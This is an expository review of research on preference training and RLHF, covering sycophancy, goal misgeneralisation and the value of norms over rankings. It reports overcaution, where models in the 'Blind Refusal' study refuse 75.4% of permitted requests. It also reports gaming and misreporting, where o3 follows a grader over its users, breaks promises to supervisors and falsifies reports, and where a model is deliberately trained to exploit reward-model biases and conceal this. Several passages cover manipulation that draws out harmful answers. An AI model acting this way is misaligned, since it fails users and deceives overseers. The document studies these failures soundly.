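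An experiment with DPO gives more direct evidence about preference training. Standard DPO can keep widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, even when the model has little basis for choosing between them. Huang and colleagues limited this gap according to how uncertain the model was. In training runs with Mistral-7B, the limit removed 850 confident errors, up to 35.3% of those made after standard DPO, with no loss on the general reasoning tests they used. The form of the preference objective therefore affects overconfidence, at least in one small model trained for several passes over the data. The experiment does not show how much of GPT-4's change had the same cause.

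### What a post-mortem can establish

A company investigating its own model has data that outsiders lack. OpenAI could score stored outputs with each reward signal, trace a word's use through training and search the fine-tuning data, and it found a specific reward to remove. Outsiders can measure a released model but usually can't see which rewards its developer used. The Times could check the GPT-4o story only through interviews, but they revealed that the version restored in April was also sycophantic.

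To establish that a signal caused a behaviour, developers would need to retrain the model without that signal, keep everything else the same, and compare the results over several runs. This is expensive for a large model. It is cheaper to test whether the reward favours the behaviour, as OpenAI did for the goblins. Its post on GPT-4o reports no similar comparison of how the thumbs signal scored sycophantic and honest answers. Even if the reward clearly favoured the behaviour, that would not show how much of the behaviour it caused, since the base policy, other rewards and the choice between candidate models all contribute.

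Post-mortems also give little idea of how common such faults are, because companies can investigate only what someone notices. Users complained about GPT-4o almost immediately, and "goblin" is unusual enough to be easy to count. But a keyword search can't find advice that sides with the wrong person in a quarrel, or a false date given with 99% confidence. A company may also notice a problem and decide not to publish anything about it.

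The two incidents show that a written norm, good test results and satisfied users do not together ensure the intended behaviour, since GPT-4o had all three when OpenAI released it. The incidents are weaker evidence about RLHF based on hired raters' comparisons. Unlike hired raters, people who press a thumbs button choose when to respond, judge one answer at a time and rate replies to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues expect to make sycophancy worse. Neither incident shows how much these differences matter.

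## Does the trained behaviour hold in situations the feedback did not cover?

RLHF's objective is an average over the training prompts, so it doesn't specify how the model should answer other prompts. The model's behaviour on those prompts depends on which rule it learned, and several rules can earn the same training reward. This would be true even if the reward model made no errors.

Suppose the training prompts contain many false beliefs, all of them popular myths like the one about the Great Wall, and the reward favours correcting them. A model could learn to correct any claim it has good evidence against, or only popular myths. Both rules produce the same answers in training. But if a user misremembers the safe dose of a medicine, only the first rule would lead the model to correct the mistake.

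*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases from other areas of machine learning. In one, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. In the other, a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The theorem on new prompts described earlier avoids such cases by assuming that training explores nearly all the features that matter later.

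### Goal misgeneralisation in a maze

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies it with a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so pursuing the proxy goal of reaching that corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

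A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best at reaching the corner falls short of the best possible return for reaching the cheese by more than a constant C, where returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of training mazes and a share β of deployment mazes are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

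Real training finds only an approximately optimal policy, such as one whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, one such policy pursues the corner perfectly and loses more than β·C on average in deployment. Their proof uses a policy that always heads for the corner and, when several routes are equally good for reaching it, takes the one that is worst for the true goal. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of mazes.

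For example, if 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 in reward during training. If all deployment mazes are distinguishing and C is 0.5, it loses more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on which rules the network learns most readily, which the theorem doesn't model.

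In the experiments, standard training often produced a mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese, unless about 10% of the training mazes distinguished between those two goals. In another maze game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

The proposed remedy is to train the policy to minimise regret instead of maximising average return. Regret is the gap between the policy's return in a maze and the best possible return there, and training tries to minimise it on whatever mix of mazes makes it largest. Since the policy can see the whole maze, an ideal policy would have zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of this ideal therefore loses at most ε on any mix of the same mazes, however rare the distinguishing mazes were in the original training data.

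Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated this with algorithms that repeatedly train on the mazes with the highest estimated regret. All of them trained the mouse to seek the cheese when only 1% of mazes were distinguishing. The most advanced algorithm, which used the best possible return in each maze, still worked when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. Without that information, the same algorithm did worse than standard training in a harder game with keys and chests, because it estimated regret badly.

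### How far the maze result applies to language models

The experiments use only small grid worlds, but the first theorem rests on a simple argument about averages that also applies to prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that mishandles 1% of training prompts loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Ziegler and colleagues' test with a known reward showed that RLHF can stop well short of its optimum, so training may not correct a loss that small.

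Unlike the mouse, a language model has already been pretrained on a great deal of text about honesty, medicine and what people usually want. This may make the intended rule easier to learn than a narrow substitute, but it could also make some unintended rules easier to learn, such as agreeing with whoever is speaking. The theorem can't establish which effect is larger.

The remedy is harder to apply to RLHF. Regret compares answers to the same prompt, so the unknown constant in a Bradley-Terry reward cancels out. But calculating regret requires the highest true reward any answer could earn, and developers have only the learned reward. A search for prompts with high apparent regret would find some where the policy answers badly and others where the reward model greatly overrates an answer.

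Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in situations that distinguish between plausible rules, and that the reward is reliable in those situations. With RLHF, the reward is not reliable wherever raters can't judge the answers. Developers can still write prompts on which two plausible rules disagree. In the medicine example, they would add false beliefs that are not popular myths and give raters the means to check them.

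### Five measures of trustworthiness

General preference data may also contain little information about qualities that developers care about. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five such qualities before and after training in Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

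They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO. PPO used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that ranked the preferred answer higher in 69% of held-out pairs. The table compares the finished models with the pretrained ones. Its percentages are relative changes averaged over all four models and both methods.

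| Quality | Test | Overall change | Where most of it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations for each of about 1,200 provocative prompts | No clear change | Slight rise in supervised fine-tuning, then a fall with PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | 150% more agreement | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% fewer failures | Both stages |
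| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% lower accuracy | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Revealing details that the user had asked to keep private, over 1,800 prompts | 12% more leakage | PPO or DPO |

The share of wrong actions missed fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO, but agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%.

Most of the decline in truthfulness and the increase in stereotyping came from imitating preferred answers, before any training on comparisons, although the paper's title suggests that RLHF caused these changes. The two stages can also have opposite effects, as with toxicity. Imitation taught the model some toxicity because 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, but the comparisons taught it to avoid toxicity because the share was higher among the rejected answers, at 8.6%.

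The ethics and stereotype results may also share a cause. In the ethics test, the models had to say whether an action was against human morality. Every action was wrong, so the correct answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, yes was always the biased answer. A model that just became more likely to say yes would do better on the first test and worse on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the stereotype result. Adding morally acceptable actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

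Privacy is the clearest case of a model learning a rule that fits the feedback but fails in other situations. In the test, a user shares some information, asks the model to protect it, and then asks the model to reveal it. Li and colleagues think that comparisons about helpfulness made the models more willing to comply with the latest request without teaching them why privacy matters. In most conversations, a helpful assistant should comply with the latest request.

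These models are small and old by current standards. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger ones, because earlier work found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. But developers now often collect data on safety and privacy, so these effect sizes probably don't apply to current products. The study still shows that improvement on one quality is poor evidence of improvement on another.

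### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A model can earn a high reward in almost any kind of training by working out what the grader rewards and producing it. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of tests. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking is narrower. It means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and a model can learn a particular exploit without being reward-seeking.

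*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Such reasoning is informative but unreliable as a measure, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. The researchers therefore changed the belief and watched the behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

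gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate of the style when the leadership prefers it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents must describe both parties. If they described only the grader, a model whose goal was to please users might adopt the grader's preferred style by inferring that users liked it too.

The researchers applied this to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the leadership, users or an invented European law. The gaps among those three changed much less.

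Another experiment examined honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
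| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers tested the method on models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the ways these models cheated, so the training seems to have taught something broader than a few tricks.

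The evidence that the gap grew during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Differences between the invented documents could favour one party, but they can't easily explain the growth, since every version of o3 read the same documents. The evidence from newer models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

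### What this implies for RLHF

The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, and the grader in the documents scores code automatically, so the result is not evidence that RLHF produces reward-seeking. Coding tasks give strong clues about what the grader checks, while a conversation may give fewer. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of rewards in conversation, but they did not test this, and most of their tests involved coding.

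The underlying problem does apply to RLHF. If the reward favours what the developers want, a model that correctly predicts the reward and acts on the prediction earns as much as one that pursues the aims its developers intended, so no graded situation distinguishes the two. More varied prompts may therefore not help, although they do help against a narrower substitute goal, such as correcting only popular myths. The two models would behave differently when the reward-predicting model predicted that nobody was grading it, or that the grader wanted something else.

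The order of training may matter too, since many products go through both kinds. If a model already attends to graders when preference training begins, comparisons that favour honesty could teach it only that honesty is rewarded in such conversations. Højmark and colleagues think this is likely to become a problem, but their evidence is preliminary. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, training against scheming generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

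A model can also learn to exploit the biases of an RLHF reward model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to do this and to hide it, then released the model so that others could practise detecting the behaviour. Their work shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary RLHF would produce one.

### What preference training changes inside a network

Researchers can also look for the learned rule inside the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019. In each layer, thousands of neurons add to the network's running representation of the text:

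layer's contribution = m₁·v₁ + m₂·v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers for neuron i, and mᵢ measures how active the neuron is on the current text. The team trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the network's internal state, then picked the 128 neurons whose vᵢ pointed most nearly in the classifier's toxic direction. When these neurons are active, the model is more likely to produce insults and obscenities.

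Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the network's weights, including the toxic neurons' value vectors, had barely changed. The neurons had become less active because small changes across many layers shifted the representation away from the states that trigger them. The researchers could bring the toxic behaviour back by making the neurons easier to activate. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capacity for toxic language rather than removed it.

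Later work supports the conclusion but revises the proposed mechanism. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT2-medium and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took each model as it was before DPO and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of the neurons shifted away from toxicity and the others shifted towards it, for a net reduction.

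Researchers agree less on where in a network such changes occur. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) found that the effect of preference tuning in one pair of 1-billion-parameter models was concentrated in a few middle layers. This need not contradict Yang and colleagues, since an effect can be spread over many neurons within a few layers. The two studies also examined different behaviours.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, extended the question beyond toxicity to tasks such as summarisation and answering from supplied evidence. They switched off one component of a network at a time and measured whether the preferred behaviour became more or less likely. On the same prompt, some components often promoted the preferred behaviour while others suppressed it. DPO rearranged these effects and could weaken the suppression, but some could remain.

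Toxic output should remain possible after training, because the objective's ideal policy keeps some probability on everything the base policy could produce. A model may also need to represent toxic language to recognise it.

A suppressed behaviour does an ordinary user no harm if it never appears, but an unusual prompt or later training could bring it back. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO and similar methods are vulnerable to both, and propose training that makes the network's internal representations of toxic and harmless text similar. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports more favourable results for DPO. In most settings, DPO made models resist harmful requests better than the other methods tested did, both before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data, though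 that fine-tuning sometimes weakened the resistance considerably.

### Evidence that good behaviour carries over

In some of the earliest RLHF experiments, the trained behaviour generalised well. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models on Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles without training them on news. The models' summaries were nearly as good as the human-written ones, and better than those from models trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions about code or in languages other than English, although these were rare in its fine-tuning data. They showed this with selected prompts, so it is weaker evidence than the news result.

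More recently, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often a model's advice neglects the user's goal, including on prompts that encourage it to put warmth first. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model, one type of failure occurred on 52.3% of prompts both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but on only 13.8% after DPO. Across all the prompts that encourage warmth, failures fell from 30.8% in the pretrained model to 7.7% after DPO, and nearly all of the improvement came from DPO. The benchmark is newer than the model, so the model's developers can't have trained on these prompts, though their preference data may have contained similar ones. The result also counts against the idea that preference training generally makes models more sycophantic.

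The broader claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation is disputed. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which training on one area of mathematics, such as geometry, improved performance in another, such as algebra. Results like this come mainly from tasks with checkable answers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when its training data is suitable.

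The form of preference training may also affect how well the behaviour holds in new situations. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the log ratio that serves as DPO's implicit reward was up to 7% less accurate than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data.

Good behaviour might carry over to new situations most widely if training shaped a general character instead of many separate habits. In the human writing used for pretraining, people who are honest about one thing tend to be honest about others, so a network may represent honesty as a single trait. Rewarding honesty in some conversations could then strengthen it in all of them.

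The evidence that trained behaviour carries over to new situations is mostly indirect and covers bad traits as well as good ones. The creature metaphors that OpenAI rewarded in one ChatGPT personality also appeared in the others. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to cheat on its tasks made it misbehave on unrelated prompts. If unwanted traits can carry over like this, wanted ones plausibly can too, but neither example shows that preference training produces a stable good character.

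Good answers to new prompts don't by themselves show that the trained behaviour holds, because a reward-seeking model would also behave well wherever it expected a grader to reward good behaviour. A stricter test is to change the model's beliefs about the grader, since a robustly honest model should keep its promise whatever it believes the grader wants. The early version of o3 came closer to this than the late one, but it still broke its promise in 24% of runs when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

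## Do preference labels carry the norms behind them?

Developers who train a model to be honest want it to follow a norm, a standard that applies in new situations as well as familiar ones. Raters may understand that norm well, but reinforcement learning passes on only their choices. How much of the norm the model learns therefore depends on how much of it those choices can record.

### What a norm contains that a ranking lacks

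In RLHF, a preference is an ordering of two options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a "thin" concept, because it records that one option is better but not why. Honesty and health are "thick" concepts, which also describe what is good or bad about an option. Researchers often overlook this difference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

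One norm is that an assistant should not reveal a private person's home address. The reason is that a stranger could use the address to harass someone. The norm's scope is limited to private people, so it doesn't cover a shop's address. It has exceptions, such as when a user asks the assistant to repeat an address she gave it herself. It usually takes priority over being helpful, but it may give way when an ambulance needs to find a patient. It also forbids revealing the address, which is stronger than ranking that answer below another.

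A comparison can fail to record a prohibition. If both answers reveal an address that should be withheld, the rater still has to pick one, perhaps the better written. The label is the same as it would be for two harmless answers that differ in style, and a Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero point that could mark both as unacceptable. *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that human societies align people's behaviour by classifying actions as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. Developers can recover some of that classification by including an answer that withholds the address, but only for the cases they include.

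A learned reward can also let other qualities outweigh a prohibition. Suppose that, other things being equal, raters choose a true answer over a false one 99% of the time, a warm answer over a cold one 90% of the time, a detailed answer over a terse one 90% of the time, and a neatly formatted answer over a messy one 60% of the time. A reward that adds these features up subtracts 4.6 for falsehood and adds 2.2 for warmth, 2.2 for detail and 0.4 for formatting. A false answer with all three advantages then scores 0.2 higher than a true answer with none of them. Raters who consider falsehood forbidden would still reject it. A neural network can learn more complicated rules than addition, but to learn this one it needs comparisons in which the false answer is better in every other way.

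### Two raters, one label

Suppose an essay uses "infer" where it should use "imply", and a user asks whether the word is correct. One answer politely corrects it. The other says that the sentence is fine and that anyone could have looked it up. Two raters, Anna and Ben, give identical labels preferring the polite correction, but Anna rejects the other answer because it is false, while Ben rejects it because it is rude.

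The next user makes the same mistake, but now the choice is between a rude correction and a polite falsehood. Anna picks the correction and Ben picks the falsehood.

Suppose raters choose the polite correction in the original pair 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. A reward model could produce this gap by rewarding accuracy, courtesy or both.

| Reward for accuracy | Reward for courtesy | Predicted choice of the polite correction over the rude falsehood | Predicted choice of the rude correction over the polite falsehood |
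|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three rewards fit the original data equally well. If the base policy gave the rude correction and the polite falsehood equally often, a policy trained from it at η = 10 on the reward in the last row would give the falsehood almost every time.

Developers can fix this particular problem by collecting both kinds of pair. If raters chose the polite correction over the rude falsehood 98% of the time, and the rude correction over the polite falsehood 90% of the time, the rewards would have to be about 3.0 for accuracy and 0.85 for courtesy. (If Anna and Ben went on disagreeing, a single reward would blend their norms, with the drawbacks described earlier.)

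But Anna's own norm is still ambiguous. She may object to false statements because they mislead the user, or she may think an assistant should never write anything false. Both norms lead to the same choices about grammar, but to different choices when someone asks for a ghost story. A developer who thought of that case could settle it with another comparison, whereas a person who knew Anna's reason could work out the answer without an example.

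If raters applied a norm correctly to every possible pair of answers, including refusals, their choices would show which answer the norm favours in every situation, but not why. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of those pairs, and the network has to extrapolate to the rest.

### Labels as judgements against a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the idea that AI should satisfy preferences, but they view RLHF more favourably. They point out that raters usually answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than report what they personally want. Philosophers call these judgements of goodness of a kind. A rater may enjoy a cruel joke and still mark it as harmful. On this view, labels are evidence about a standard, and RLHF already aligns models with norms for a particular role, even though developers describe it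 as matching preferences.

The question put to raters matters a lot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories, and most of them saying yes. Those answers are a reasonable guide to what users would enjoy, but not to whether the model should produce the stories, because that also depends on the law and on writers' interests. One alternative is to give copyright holders a veto. For judgements of harm, developers might give more weight to the people most affected, since a majority may not notice the harm.

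The paper proposes that developers aim for standards that fit a system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would allow for being wrong about what a user wants, respect both the request and the values behind it, and consider other people's interests. It would also recognise that some choices have no best option, and help the user decide without pretending there is one.

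Comparisons handle choices of that last kind badly. The paper's example is a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Suppose raters split evenly between an answer that recommends staying and one that recommends moving. They might consider the two equally good or find them impossible to compare. To tell which, developers could add a better-written version of the advice to stay. If the original answers were equally good, raters should prefer the improved version to both. If they were incomparable, raters might prefer the improved version to the original advice to stay 90% of the time and still split evenly between it and the advice to move.

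No Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce that pattern. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit scores the improved advice to stay 0.58 higher than the advice to move, and the original advice to stay 0.58 lower. If the base policy gave only the two original answers, each half the time, training at η = 10 would make it recommend moving 99.7% of the time, although raters never favoured that answer.

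Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for limited tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against comfort, but they doubt that a reward learned in one context will work in others. They suggest, among other things, training assistants on human judgements of good assistance. This changes the question raters answer, which may help considerably, but it doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because a comparison still records only which response the raters chose.

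### What written guidelines add

Labels can carry a norm that raters would not have applied on their own. Ouyang and colleagues used guidelines to decide what a label would mean, telling raters to put helpfulness first for training data and truthfulness first for evaluation. Careful guidelines might teach both Anna and Ben to put accuracy before courtesy, and they would then agree on the case that had divided them.

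Researchers can take great care in collecting preference labels, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Sixteen annotators compared long research reports on four dimensions of quality. Before starting, each annotator judged 20 practice pairs that the researchers had already labelled after extensive discussion. Annotators had to match at least 80% of those labels and then debrief with the lead annotator. For every real pair, they wrote one to three sentences giving the main reason for their choice, such as one report contradicting itself on a timeline.

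An 80% threshold does not guarantee that annotators share a norm. An annotator who always put courtesy before accuracy would pass if the two conflicted in no more than four of 20 practice pairs, although a good debrief might catch this. The annotators' written reasons would reveal such a difference, but each entry in the preference dataset contains only a query, the accepted report and the rejected one, so an ordinary reward model trained on that dataset is not trained on the reasons.

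One person may pick an answer on impulse, while another may check the facts, consider who could be harmed and reach an overall judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss methods that aim for what people would prefer if they knew more or had thought for longer. These methods help when a preference rests on a mistake. They give less guidance when a person's values change without new information, since neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed.

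*Value Drifts* (2025) tests how far preference training changes a model's values by tracking the stances models take during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set most of these stances, and preference training on widely used datasets then changed them little or not at all. Preference training could override those stances when the researchers built synthetic pairs whose two answers differed more in values, though the result depended on the algorithm.

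The experiment with synthetic pairs shows that choices between answers can shift a model's values, which supports the defence of labels. The result with ordinary datasets suggests that developers can't rely on this effect. If two answers express similar values, choosing between them teaches the model little about values, even if the rater has studied the guidelines carefully.

### From what people choose to what a model should do

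Some critics think preference labels have a problem that comes before any question of data quality. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, starts from David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. A label is a fact about what a rater clicked. The rater may have acted from a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or a wish to influence the system. The label is the same in every case, and Spizzirri concludes that no amount of further data on behaviour can resolve the ambiguity.

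Preference labels can provide some evidence of raters' motives. A whim is unlikely to recur in repeated comparisons, and a misunderstanding may disappear once the rater has the right information. But the data can't settle which motives should count. Developers need a premise for that, such as "the model should do what careful raters judge best under these guidelines". Once they accept such a premise, labels support conclusions about how the model should behave.

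Spizzirri anticipates this kind of reply and answers that it only moves the gap to the assumption. Believing in objective moral facts wouldn't close the gap either, because developers would still need to know whether raters' choices track those facts. This is right, but parents and legislators also need moral premises that they can't derive from observation. The argument is a reason for developers to state and defend their premise, but it doesn't address how well labels convey a norm once people have agreed on it.

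The paper's argument from value pluralism bears more directly on reward models. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward puts all answers on one scale, so it assumes such a measure exists. Developers can instead keep a separate score for each value and discard only the options that some other option matches or beats on every score. Spizzirri replies that the system must still choose among the remaining options, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time.

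People face the same problem, however. A judge can decide a hard case without believing in a fixed exchange rate between mercy and deterrence. So pluralism doesn't rule out a trained model acting well, but it does give good reason to doubt that one learned number represents what people value, especially when training optimises hard for that number.

Spizzirri limits the claim to "closed" specifications, which stop changing in response to the activity they govern, and accepts RLHF for bounded tools that people monitor. Spizzirri worries about more autonomous systems, which may meet situations that nobody considered when the reward was fixed.

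### When norms conflict

Raters' guidelines for chat models usually combine several norms, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current training gives models a separate disposition for each norm but no reliable way to decide between them.

The argument uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between prima facie duties and what someone ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action, but a stronger duty can outweigh it. What someone ought to do all things considered depends on weighing every duty that applies. If keeping a promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident, the promise still matters, but preventing the accident matters more. Millière thinks that preference training reinforces responses to particular kinds of prompt without teaching the model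 to weigh duties in this way. When two dispositions conflict, the wording of the request determines which is stronger. A user who makes the need for help sound compelling can therefore get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

Millière argues that some successful requests are plausible, and that models can often recognise an implausible story when asked about it directly. This is a reply to the objection that the model simply fails to see through an unlikely story. People fall for manipulation too, particularly when tired or under time pressure, but they can stop and consider which obligation matters more, and they get better at it with training.

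According to Millière, real deliberation requires a model to detect a conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters in context, resolve the conflict on principle and then act accordingly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may still lack this ability. Millière gives examples in which DeepSeek's R1 noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then produced the harmful content anyway. OpenAI's o1 resisted manipulation better than an earlier model on one test, but still failed against 28% of the attacks.

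The failures are well documented, but the explanation for them is less certain. The paper's own demonstrations are a handful of conversations with one model, and it doesn't compare people and models on the same requests. Both reasoning models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The philosopher Seth Lazar is much more positive about recent models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes an experiment in which models wrote the criteria for a good moral analysis of a case, as philosophers had done for an earlier benchmark. The models' criteria matched the experts' with a score of up to 89%. In an earlier test, models analysed the cases themselves and the benchmark's creators graded the results. The best models scored about 60 to 70%.

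Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and most of this evidence concerns understanding. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026), a study that Lazar worked on, found a wide gap between the two. It tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, open to a justified exception or imposed by someone without legitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. They engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve compliance in 57.5% of cases, but this didn't stop them from refusing.

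The models seem to have learned a norm without its exceptions. They mention the reasons that would justify an exception in their answers, but those reasons have little effect on what the models do. However, the study doesn't trace the fault to comparisons. Lazar blames post-training in general and, for OpenAI's models, suspects the company's written rules. Those models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusal was justified, while xAI's Grok helped with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two somewhat better.

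Models may also hold less consistent values on topics far from their training. Lazar and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each step made an outcome clearly more worth choosing, and had models choose between these statements and unrelated ones. A model with coherent values should choose a statement more often as it moves up the ladder. A pretrained model scored 10% for coherence, and the best of the trained models scored 70 to 80%. The trained models were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training than on others, as one would expect if they had learned norms with too narrow a scope. Lazar has yet to test this explanation.

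Ordinary moral advice shows a similar limit, without any attempt at manipulation. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models reproduced human judgements only where people largely agreed. Where people disagree, there may be no single norm to learn, so the mismatch is not necessarily a failure of training. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests that mainly compare a model's verdicts with people's may miss the reasoning that matters in deployment. For example, a model that had learned Ben's norm would pass such a test if the false answers were also the rude ones.

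### Predicting what people do

A norm describes how people should behave, which often differs from how they do behave. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used this difference to examine what post-training changes in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 pairs of open models from 23 families. Each pair had a pretrained model and its "aligned" version, typically trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF or DPO.

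The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value over time. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible decision, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. Within each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions won.

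They repeated the comparison on games played only once and on choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. The table leaves out pairs in which either model assigned, on average, less than 80% of its probability to valid decisions, or in which both models predicted people's decisions poorly.

| Human decisions | Wins for the pretrained model | Wins for the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
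| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Pretrained models won 213 of 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, and aligned models won most of the comparisons in other games. In bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but pretrained models won 82 to 4 from the second round on, when people could respond to what the other player had done.

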